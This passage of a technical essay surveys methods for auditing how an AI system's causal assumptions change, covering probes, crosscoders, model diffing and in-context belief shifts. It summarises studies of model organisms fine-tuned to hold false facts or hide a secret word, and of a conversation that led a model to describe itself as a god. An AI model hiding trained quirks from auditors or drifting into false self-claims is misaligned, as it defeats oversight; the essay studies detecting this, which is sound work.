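The auditor can realign the activations without labels by running both versions on the same records and fitting a function that converts the new activations into the old ones. The auditor then applies the old probe to the converted activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this on nine cases in which probes had drifted during continued training. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations, restored the probe's performance in all nine. Rotation accounted for only about half of the drift, and correcting the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along roughly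 16 to 64 directions. An auditor who allows only rotations may therefore mistake a change of encoding for a lost variable.

Realignment assumes that the new version still represents whatever the map recovers from it. Suppose the new version no longer represents vibration but still represents heat, and vibrating pumps are usually hot. The map can then approximate the old vibration reading fairly well from heat. To catch this, the auditor can test the realigned probe on hot pumps that aren't vibrating.

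Some researchers choose not to refit the probe after training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe for a model's beliefs on the unmodified model, checks that it generalises there, then freezes it and uses it to score the fine-tuned versions. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and narrower body of text.) The check catches a probe that was poor from the start, but it can't show whether fine-tuning changed a belief or only how the model encodes it.

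The auditor can also use a shared dictionary of features. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to write each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and people work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. If the auditor uses the same list for both versions, they can compare the versions feature by feature. This assumes that both versions encode their variables linearly and that the list describes both equally well.

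The second assumption can fail on the prompts that the change affects. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used an editing method to change single facts in the language model Gemma-2-2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then measured how well a dictionary trained on the unedited model could stand in for the edited model's computation. The median score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the dictionary further on general text from the edited model did not restore the score. An auditor who validated the old dictionary on a broad sample of prompts would wrongly conclude that it still worked on prompts about the edited fact.

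### Measuring the distance between two causal models

Once the auditor has a causal model for each version, the structural Hamming distance can measure how much the two differ. *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013) defines it as the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs. Model B drops the arrow from wear to failure in Model A and adds one from vibration to failure, so the distance is 2.

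*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains that this measure doesn't really compare the effects of interventions, and describes an alternative, the structural intervention distance. Roughly, this counts the ordered pairs (X, Y) for which setting X has a different effect on Y in the two models. The pump example has six ordered pairs, and two of them differ because setting wear and setting vibration each have a different effect on failure in the two models.

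The two counts agree here by coincidence. Suppose that training leaves Model A's arrows alone but lowers the probability that a worn pump fails from 0.5 to 0.1. The failure rates are then:

| | Model A | Model B | Model A with P(F \| W) lowered to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14% | 14% | 6% |
| No vibration, do(V = 0) | 14% | 6.2% | 6% |
| No wear, do(W = 0) | 5% | 9.2% | 5% |
| Arrows changed from Model A | – | 2 | 0 |

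In the last column no arrow has changed, so the Hamming distance is zero, but preventing wear is worth much less. Under the original Model A, prevention lowers the failure rate by 9 percentage points, so the operator should be willing to pay up to 9% of the cost of a failure for it on each pump. After the revision, it lowers the rate by only 1 point.

The distance can also be too large. Inserting metal fatigue between vibration and failure gives a distance of 3 (if fatigue is treated as an unconnected variable in the old graph), even if a damper prevents exactly as many failures as before.

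*A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) measures how much the effects of interventions differ, instead of only counting the pairs. But its method takes two graphs and a single dataset and returns zero when the graphs are the same, so it would also miss the change to worn pumps.

An auditor would do better to report the answers for the interventions that the operator could carry out. "The forecast benefit of a damper rose from nothing to 7.8 points" is more useful to a factory manager than any distance. The report should also include the forecast without intervention, because the failure rate under do(V = 0) is almost the same in the last two columns of the table, even though a damper prevents failures only in Model B.

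The difference also has to exceed the measurement error. With the behavioural method based on either-or goals, and a system competent at goals up to depth 50 (δ = 0.04), the error could be as large as about 7 points for a rate of 14% and 5 points for a rate of 6.2%. These rates differ by only 7.8 points, so the auditor couldn't be sure that anything had changed. The system would have to be competent at goals up to a depth of about 120 before the difference exceeded the combined error.

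### Estimating only the difference

Recovering two complete causal models is wasteful if they differ in only one arrow. Statisticians who study genes have the same problem. They want to know which regulatory links differ between healthy and diseased tissue, and don't need the thousands that are the same. *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs* (Wang, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first method that provably finds the differences, given enough data, without recovering either model.

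Their method compares regression coefficients. Suppose each version of the pump system generates several thousand imaginary records that include wear, and the auditor uses wear and vibration to predict failure. With records from Model A, the coefficient is 0.45 for wear and 0 for vibration. With records from Model B, it is 0 for wear and 0.30 for vibration. Both coefficients have changed, so both arrows go into the difference graph. The effect of wear on vibration is 0.8 in both versions, so the graph leaves out that arrow. After finding the changed links, Wang and colleagues determine the direction of some of them by comparing the variance that the regressions leave unexplained.

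Estimating the changes directly can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In *Direct Estimation of Difference Between Structural Equation Models in High Dimensions*, Ghoshal and Honorio (2019) give a method for which this number grows with the number of changed arrows, but only with the logarithm of the number of variables.

These methods also detect changes in the strength of a causal effect. *Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (2024) defines the difference graph on the full causal models, not just their arrows, because changes are often numerical. When Model A lowers the risk for worn pumps to 0.1, the coefficient for wear falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The difference graph therefore includes the arrow from wear to failure, even though both versions of the model have it.

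For an AI system, getting the data is the hard part. If the imaginary records leave out wear, the coefficient for vibration is 0.30 under both models and the difference graph is empty. The auditor could use probe readings in place of recorded variables, but then the encoding problem returns. If the probe has drifted and gives half its former value for vibration, the coefficient doubles from 0.30 to 0.60, and the method shows a stronger arrow that training did not create.

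Wang and colleagues, like Ghoshal and Honorio, also require the variables to have a common causal order, so no arrow can reverse between the two graphs. This assumption suits biology better than audits. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (2026) justifies it by treating the two populations as one system under different interventions, which can cut or alter arrows but can't give a variable new causes. Retraining isn't limited in this way, so a system that used to assume that vibration heats the bearing could come to assume that a hot bearing causes vibration. Models A and B happen to share the order wear, vibration, failure, but an auditor has no grounds to assume a common order before seeing the result.

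### Traces of narrow training

Model diffing compares the two networks' internals without using a causal model. Researchers hope it will show auditors what changed without their having to guess where to look. They test the methods on "model organisms", models they have fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as treating an invented fact as true.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted the old activations from the new ones at a middle layer, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. These averages still contained information about the fine-tuning. The researchers used a technique called Patchscope to turn each average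 into a list of words, and at the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. Adding the average to the activations while the model wrote (known as steering) produced text that resembled the training data.

They then gave these clues to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The test covered 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, 6 had learned from harmful advice, 6 played a game in which they hid a secret word, and 1 had acquired a fondness for cats. A second AI model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that it had identified the topic:

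| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Clues from the activations, plus 5 prompts to each model | 91% | 30% |
| Clues from the activations only | 82% | 24% |
| No clues, but 50 prompts to each model | 39% | 1% |

The comparison with ordinary questioning is impressive, but the traces may come from the artificial way researchers make model organisms. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training document is about the same subject, the model can reduce its error by representing that subject constantly, whatever the input. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten on the subject shrank the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2. In one small model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so part of the reduction there may come from less successful training. Broad training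 of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

A grade of 2 would be of limited use in the pump case. It would mean the agent had discovered that the new training was about pumps, which the company could have told the auditor. A list of prominent words may look the same whether the documents argue that vibration breaks pumps or that it doesn't, because the two kinds of document share most of their vocabulary.

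### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a dictionary that researchers train on two models at once. It converts both models' activations for the same text into one short list of active features, then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of each model. Every feature has two directions, d_old and d_new, one for each model. The relative size of the two indicates where a feature belongs:

R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_new‖ + ‖d_old‖)

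A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it is specific to the new version.

Training the dictionary can distort these numbers. Barez and colleagues report that one common way of keeping the list of features short led crosscoders to falsely identify features as new. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that features specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to several unrelated things. A control on synthetic data indicated that the dictionary's training can partly produce such properties. Better designs help, but Barez and colleagues warn that these methods still can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one whose direction it merely changed, which is the problem the auditor started with.

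Ordinary crosscoders also tend to miss small changes, since a rare feature contributes little to the total error that training reduces. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed *Delta-Crosscoder* to counter this. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the two models, and requires those features alone to predict the difference between the models' activations. They also collected 100,000 responses to general prompts from each model and ran both models on all of them, so that the training data would contain text in which the models behave differently.

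Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, whose trained behaviours involved false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. For each one, they steered with the three features most specific to the version after training. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two settings of a standard crosscoder succeeded on four each, though the paper also lists five for one of them. The paper calls the other methods' failures false positives, but they are misses, so the comparison gives little information about false alarms.

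In a separate control for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature that could have differed, so the method did not find differences between identical models. But identical copies also have identical encodings, so this control can't show whether the method raises false alarms when the encoding changes and the beliefs don't. To test that, an auditor would want a third version of the system, trained for as long on text that gives it no reason to revise its beliefs about pumps.

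If the company replaces its system with one of a different design, the old probes won't fit, because the new network has different layers and may split text into different tokens. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) adapted the method to this situation by giving each model a private part of the dictionary that can't contribute to reconstructing the other model. On synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually produced more false alarms. They argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile in safety work, where missing a feature is worse than making an unnecessary check.

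They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million matched pairs of activations. One feature private to Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. One private to Llama represented American exceptionalism. To check whether such features were exclusive to one model, they translated each one into the other model with a separately trained linear map and had an AI judge compare the effects of steering. By this test, the private features were more exclusive than those of a standard crosscoder. A feature could still wrongly pass as exclusive if both models represent the same content but their encodings aren't related linearly.

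### A changed feature or a changed relation

None of these diffing methods has recovered a changed causal relation. They find features, which are at most variables or topics. The closest result is in the Delta-Crosscoder study, where steering the original model with one feature made it endorse a false claim it otherwise rejected, that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. This ties the feature to a particular belief but doesn't show what the model would predict for a cake baked at 350°F. The words that activate the feature most include "cake", "temperature" and "450", but a list of words doesn't show which variables affect which.

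Circuit-Diff compares connections as well as features. For each version of the model, Friedman and Song built an attribution graph, which traces how much each feature contributes to an answer through later features. After they changed one fact, 94.4% of the features in the new graph counted as new by a simple count. When they discounted changes as small as those on unrelated facts, 14% remained. Activating a selection of the new features together in the unedited model pushed it further towards the new answer than activating an equal number of features chosen for their influence on the answer (9.98 against 5.90 in the model's raw scores). But ranking features by changes in their connections alone did no better than choosing them at random.

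*Circuit-Diff* edits facts directly, whereas *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) follows ordinary fine-tuning. It compares the strongest 5% of connections before and after training, and finds that most of those added or deleted are in the middle layers. Such counts depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), large components give a stable picture that differs little between tasks, while single neurons give a task-specific picture that varies from example to example. At either scale, the connections describe the network's computation, so a new one in a middle layer could belong to a revised assumption about pumps or to the same assumption in a new place.

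To test the arrow itself, the auditor can run the same interchange intervention on both versions, using records that list both wear and vibration. If swapping in another pump's vibration changes the new version's forecast but not the old version's, the new version has started to treat vibration as relevant to failure even when the record lists wear. Each version needs its own alignment map because training may have moved the encoding. The auditor should choose both maps from the same restricted class and search equally thoroughly for each, since unequal searches could produce the difference in results.

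Laubrock's study also exchanges activations between the versions, which is a useful addition. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage of post-training, swapping internal states after the middle layers carried the changed authorship judgement from one version to the other when the states were for the words after the text, but not when they were for the words of the text itself. This places the change between reading the text and answering the question, rather than in how the models represent the text in those layers. For the pump, the same result would be evidence of a change in what the system does with vibration. The exchange only makes sense while the two versions have similar encodings, so it suits one round of fine-tuning better than a new architecture.

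### Dating a change

If the company kept checkpoints, the auditor may also want to find out when the assumption changed, for example to identify the batch of training data responsible. The auditor could run a probe on every checkpoint and look for the first one where it works, but Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, gives reasons to doubt that this checkpoint marks the change.

Xun studied six sizes of the Pythia language models at eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four families of tightly controlled questions. At each point he measured three things:

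- How well a linear probe could read the relevant variable from the activations.
- How well the model's own output separated right answers from wrong ones.
- How much the output moved when he pushed the activations along the probe's direction, compared with random pushes of the same size.

The probes were almost perfect from step 1,000 in every model, scoring at least 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. The outputs lagged far behind. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, they scored 0.52 at first and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. It moved the output away from the right answer in four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, and toward it in one. An auditor of the largest model would therefore date the change to the start of training if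 they relied on the probe, but to the end if they relied on the outputs.

The steering result is weaker than it looks. By the end of training, the largest model gave the right answer a clearly higher score, so some part of it was using the information. The failure of pushing along the probe's direction shows that this was the wrong direction to push, not that the model ignored the variable. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was also bigger than the largest effect Xun found anywhere. The series starts at step 1,000, so it has no untrained network for checking whether the variable was already easy to read from the prompt.

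Xun preregistered two hypotheses about when control over a model's answers emerges, and both tests were indeterminate. A repetition on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern more faintly and counted only as weak support under the rules set beforehand. Despite these doubts, the results are enough for an auditor to conclude that a system starts to act on a variable at a different time from when the variable becomes readable.

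When a system drops an assumption, the opposite error may occur. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tunes them on text that omits some of the grammar's rules. The models' behaviour changes quickly, but their internal representations change slowly, so a probe could still find traces of an abandoned assumption long after the assumption had stopped affecting the system's advice.

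It is safer to ask every checkpoint the same questions about interventions and report the interval in which the answers changed. For example, the system predicted no benefit from dampers at step 20,000 but recommended them at step 30,000. If there are many checkpoints, the auditor might save time with a binary search, testing the middle checkpoint and then the middle of whichever half contains the change. This finds the right date only if the assumption changed once and did not change back. In Xun's data, 66 of 191 cases moved backwards by his measure of development, so the auditor should also test checkpoints on both sides of the apparent date.

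The checkpoint labels need checking too. Xun compared digital fingerprints of the weight files before using them and found that one public copy of a Pythia model contained identical weights under different step numbers. An auditor who compared two of those files would have wrongly concluded that training had changed nothing between those steps.

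## Following changes during a conversation or task

A system can also change its advice between messages, with no new checkpoint for an auditor to compare. Its weights stay fixed, but a report of a failed damper trial changes its activations on a later question about dampers, which may change its forecast.

### Picking up a causal rule from examples

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained small networks on a task that isolates this effect. Each sequence lists pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = βx + u, where β is the strength of x's effect on y and u is noise. β differs from one sequence to the next, so the network can't store it in its weights and has to estimate it from the pairs. The network must then predict what y would have been in one of those pairs if x had been different.

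Suppose the estimate of β from the pairs is 2, and the question is about the pair (3, 7). The noise for that pair must have been 1, so if x had been 5, y would have been 11. The network doesn't have to compute the noise separately, because the answer is always y + β(x′ − x), where x′ is the new value.

A 12-layer transformer gave nearly optimal answers after enough examples, and it needed fewer examples than three kinds of recurrent network did. Transformers without attention never improved on guessing the average, because only attention carries information from one token to another.

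Two identical copies of such a network will therefore use different causal strengths if they are given different examples. But the arrow in this task always runs from x to y, there are no hidden common causes, and the researchers trained the networks on counterfactual questions. The experiment shows that context can set the strength of an arrow, but not that it can add, remove or reverse one.

### New structure in old words

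Large language models can also reorganise their activations around a structure that appears only in the context. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. They averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens. As the sequence got longer, the activations for neighbouring words moved closer together, until a two-dimensional plot of them resembled the grid. Shortly afterwards, the model's accuracy at naming a permitted next word began to rise steeply.

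The old structure can remain in a model's activations alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions of variation in the activations still showed the ordinary week, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled ring, so an auditor who looked only at the two main directions would have reported an order the model had stopped using.

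The opposite error is also possible. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment with four open models and then asked the models to use the grid. In one task, the prompt gave a few examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down, and the model had to apply it to a new word. On the smallest grid, the models scored about 40%. Some scored above 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule but often failed to apply it to a grid they had inferred from a walk. Lepori and colleagues call these inferred representations inert.

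GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest reasoning models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Newer models may do better. As after retraining, an auditor can't conclude from a new pattern in the activations alone that the system's advice has changed.

Neither study is about causes, since a grid records only which words are neighbours.

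### Answers that change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied more ordinary text. They asked whether a probe for factual answers would keep working as a conversation went on. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They began with yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and balanced the set so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question with both possible answers and recorded its activations as it processed the word "yes" or "no". A logistic regression then found the direction in the activations that best separated right answers from wrong ones. To summarise how well the direction works on a set of questions, they use a margin:

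margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the regression's score, a⁺ is the right answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. If "no" scores 3 on the question about sound and "yes" scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative total means the wrong answers now look more factual than the right ones.

Lampinen and colleagues found a weakness in the first version using a simple control. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers, the margin became negative, even for basic science. The direction may therefore have tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers fitted a new direction on questions from both the normal and "opposite day" settings, so that it had to identify true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

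They then replayed two finished conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

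| Accuracy on questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

An auditor who monitored the conversation with general questions would have concluded that the probe still worked, because it failed only on the questions that mattered.

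The margin flipped in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the result doesn't depend on replaying somebody else's words. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker effect, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The study covers only a few conversations. The "right" answers about a model's consciousness are also open to dispute, which makes the chakras conversation the cleaner test.

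### Role-play or revision

Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality, not causal belief, and a flipped margin does not necessarily mean that the model has revised anything. They suggest that the model may be playing a role. In one experiment, they used a script of two copies of a language model arguing about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for, whereas a lasting change in its assumptions would not reverse with every message.

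Stories had much less effect. After Gemma supposedly wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its margin on related questions hardly moved. A story about a language model becoming conscious shifted the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation on the same subject. The margin therefore depends less on what the model has read than on whether the text presents the claims as the model's own.

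The researchers also extended the chakras conversation by one exchange, in which the user says that the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions then moved much of the way back but stayed below zero. This is consistent with the role-playing explanation but does not prove it, because the study did not establish how the activations change. The study also did not test whether the factuality direction affects the model's answers, since the researchers measured it after the answer was in the text.

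They tested steering with a separate direction, fitted to the activations just before the model answers. At the start of a conversation, pushing along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked as intended. So an auditor who has shown that an intervention works in one long conversation can't assume it will work in another. This applies to interchange interventions too, because an alignment map fitted to short prompts may not describe the activations fifty messages later.

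### Dictionaries that ignore time

Sparse autoencoders have a related weakness. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the standard training objective treats the features active at one token as independent of those at every other token. The objective also assumes that representing an activation takes about the same number of features early in a text as late in it.

Real activations violate both assumptions. In the models Lubana and colleagues examined, activations became more complex as the text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. On a small Gemma model, the predictable part scored 0.75 for similarity to the slow-changing component of the activations, where 1 is a perfect match.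 Standard sparse autoencoders scored between 0.35 and 0.37, and they matched the fast-changing component better. In stories, the predictable part grouped words by event, whereas the standard autoencoders tended to group together repeated words such as "and".

If a system adopts an assumption about dampers in its third message and relies on it until the thirtieth, the assumption would probably appear in the slow component. A standard dictionary is better suited to showing that somebody has just mentioned a damper. This is a conjecture, because Lubana and colleagues did not look for causal assumptions. Their method also assumes that the new information at each token is independent of that at other tokens, which they acknowledge may be false.

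### The same test for the pump

An auditor could adapt Lampinen and colleagues' test, which asked no causal questions, to the pump. Suppose a system starts with Model B, in which vibration breaks pumps, and recommends dampers. The auditor wants to know whether a conversation moves it to Model A, in which vibration is only a symptom of wear.

1. Write three balanced sets of yes-or-no questions. The first contains general causal questions, such as whether closing umbrellas would stop the rain. The second is about interventions on the pump, such as whether suppressing vibration would prevent failures. The third is about observations, such as whether vibrating pumps fail more often than still ones. Models A and B give different answers to the second set and the same answers to the third, which therefore serves as a control.

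2. Fit a direction for correct answers on the general causal questions, including versions asked on opposite day. On the pump questions, define the margin as the score of Model B's answer minus the score of Model A's. It should start out positive for the intervention questions.

3. Prepare several conversations. In one, the user reports a trial in which a factory fitted dampers to 40 pumps chosen at random and 6 of them failed. In another, the user asks the system to play an engineer who considers dampers useless. A third contains a short story about such an engineer, and a fourth adds several hundred more log entries that list vibration and failure but not wear.

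4. After every message, copy the conversation and ask each question in a separate copy, so that the questions don't influence what follows. Record the margin, the answer and the forecast failure rate with and without a damper.

5. At the end, tell the system to drop any role and advise a real factory.

If the system revises its assumptions on the basis of evidence, the trial should change its answers about interventions but not its answers about observations, and the change should remain after the last step. A change that lasts only during the role-play doesn't affect later advice, but it can harm a user who acts on it in the meantime. The additional log entries should make no difference, because both models assign them the same probability. If the entries make it more confident that vibration breaks pumps, the system is treating correlation as evidence of a cause.

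If the margin flips but the forecasts stay the same, the conversation has probably changed only the encoding, so the auditor has to refit the direction inside the conversation.

### One mechanism for several contexts

Running this test on every conversation would be impractical. But an auditor might need to study the process only once if the system handles new evidence the same way everywhere. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, found such a mechanism in very small networks.

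Each of their artificial contexts has a hidden cause with two effects, like bearing wear with vibration and failure in Model A. All three variables are either + or −, and each effect matches the cause with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. The network sees the three values in random order, written in symbols that no other context uses, and learns to predict the next symbol. If p = 0.8, one + effect means that the cause is + with probability 80%. Two + effects raise this to 94%, and one of each leaves it at 50%. In log odds, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount:

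λ = log( p / (1 − p) )

The researchers trained 45 networks, each with 4,051 parameters. In one context, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so the networks had to carry over what they had learned in the other two contexts. Most of the ability carried over. The networks were less accurate in the cases withheld from training than in other cases, but far better than chance.

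The networks use attention to average the observed symbols, and one direction in the result shows whether the evidence favours + or −, or is evenly split. This direction does not reflect the amount of evidence, because averaging two + effects gives the same result as one. The amount comes from the last normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the output. Activations are smaller after two effects than after one, so this step scales the evidence up more after two. In the withheld cases, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the networks were underconfident there.

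Mohammadpour and Franke then pushed the activations along the evidence direction. This changed the prediction for the cause, and the prediction for the unseen effect changed by nearly the amount probability theory requires. For example, if the cause is + with probability 80% and p = 0.8, the unseen effect should be + with probability 68%. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that one internal quantity controls both predictions in the right proportion.

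An auditor who understood this mechanism in two contexts could have predicted roughly what the network would do in the third. But the causal graph was the same in every context, so the network only had to revise its estimate of the cause's value. This is like working out whether a particular pump is worn, rather than whether vibration breaks pumps. Mohammadpour and Franke also caution that their results don't transfer directly to large models, and that their setup cannot establish the precise causal role of the hidden variable.

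### Auditing the revision rule

The finding suggests auditing the rule a system uses to revise its assumptions instead of each revision. A company's system may hold a million conversations with the same weights. If the system always revises its assumptions in the same way when given the same evidence, an auditor could measure that response once, then predict the system's current assumptions from the record of a conversation.

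For the pump, probability theory provides a standard to compare the system with. A pump with a damper fails with probability 14% under Model A and 6.2% under Model B. Each failure in a fair trial should therefore multiply the odds of Model A by 0.14/0.062, and each survival should multiply them by 0.86/0.938. In log odds:

| What the system reads | Correct change in the log odds of Model A |
|---|---|
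| A pump with a damper fails | +0.81 |
| A pump with a damper survives | −0.09 |
| A log entry with only vibration and failure | 0 |
| A second copy of a report it has already read | 0 |

The trial with 6 failures out of 40 adds 1.94, which multiplies the odds by 6.9. A system that started with equal probabilities for the two models should now give Model A a probability of 87%, and its forecast failure rate with dampers should rise from 10.1% to 13.0%. If only 2 of the 40 pumps had failed, the forecast should have fallen to 7.4%. An auditor can vary the number of failures, the order of the reports and the number of repetitions, then check whether the forecasts change by the right amounts.

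These figures assume that the system considers only Models A and B. A system that allows for a partial effect of vibration would adjust the arrow's strength gradually, and the auditor would need a standard with more than two candidate models.

There is some evidence that auditors could measure such rules outside toy settings. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied how language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters take up a new pattern of answering as examples of it accumulate. Without steering, their formula for the log odds that the model follows the new pattern after N examples is

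log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, γ is the weight it gives to the examples, and α measures how quickly additional examples lose their force. For independent pieces of evidence, α should be zero. The formula also predicts the point at which the new pattern becomes the more likely one:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the model follows the new pattern 12% of the time after 16 examples, 50% after 64 and 88% after 144. An auditor who tested only short conversations would see little sign of the coming change. With the fitted formula, they could predict the change and more closely inspect conversations that approach 64 examples.

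After Bigelow and colleagues added a term for steering, the formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data and at 0.97 with its crossover points. However, the held-out data differed from the rest in steering strength, so these results don't show that a rule measured on one subject will hold for another. They also don't show how the model would respond to a mix of 6 failures and 34 survivals, which the pump auditor needs to know, because all the examples pointed the same way. The formula describes average behaviour, covers only two alternatives and doesn't identify the mechanism.

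The rule must also stay the same, which is a harder requirement. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering shifts the log odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the context. Lampinen and colleagues found a conversation that reversed the effect of steering. The two studies used different models and directions, so their results don't contradict each other, but a rule fitted to short prompts could fail in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues' results with stories and role-plays suggest that the weight a model gives to a claim also depends on how the text presents it. A rule for the pump system would have to include that framing, or the auditor would predict the same revision from a trial report and from a novel that quotes it.

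If γ = 0.5 in the earlier example and a confident tone doubles it, the crossover falls from 64 examples to 16. A user can also change the rule directly. If told to "ignore trials paid for by the damper's manufacturer", the system should give reports of those trials no weight. This may be sensible, but the auditor's measurements no longer apply to that conversation unless the auditor tested such instructions.

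The auditor should therefore measure the rule on one set of machines and subjects, then use it to predict revisions on another set with different wording, sources and roles, including cases where the evidence conflicts. The auditor should predict the model's forecasts and choices, because Lepori and colleagues' results show that a model's activations can encode a pattern that the model doesn't act on. If the predictions hold, the auditor can check a sample of conversations, concentrating on those near a crossover. Otherwise, the auditor has to go back to testing the assumption directly in each conversation that matters.

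## Auditing when the system's variables are not the auditor's

An auditor who asks whether a system has an arrow from vibration to failure assumes that something in the system corresponds to vibration. Suppose the company retrains its pump system on recordings from finer sensors, and the new version has two variables in place of the single one for vibration. One is for shaking, which comes from a loose mounting and cracks the pump. The other is for humming, which comes from a worn bearing and does no damage itself. In the new version, shaking is a cause of failure, like vibration in Model B, and humming is a symptom, like vibration in Model A. Neither model describes the new version, so the auditor can't say which arrow changed.

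In an ontology mismatch, the system's variables don't correspond to the auditor's, for example because training has split, merged or replaced them.

### Two ways to set one variable

Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In a hypothetical example, Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, suppose that LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it, with these risks:

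| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 40% | 80% |
| HDL high | 10% | 30% |

Total cholesterol is low if LDL and HDL are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. A doctor could therefore set a patient's total to medium with high LDL and low HDL, for a risk of 80%, or with low LDL and high HDL, for a risk of 10%. The risk in the whole population is 48%, so "set total cholesterol to medium" could describe a helpful treatment or a harmful one. Only the low and high settings have a definite result, because each can be reached in only one way.

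A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the drug in the trial works by raising HDL, the researchers will find a risk of 10%, and their data won't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would produce a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines regard a single figure as misleading here, and the most informative answer gives every possible result.

A merged variable can have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another, so it can support a causal claim about only the first. In a variant of the example, setting total cholesterol to medium always gives a 30% risk of heart disease, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. But HDL also causes a second disease, and the rate of that disease is still either 20% or 90%, depending on how the doctor reached the medium total.

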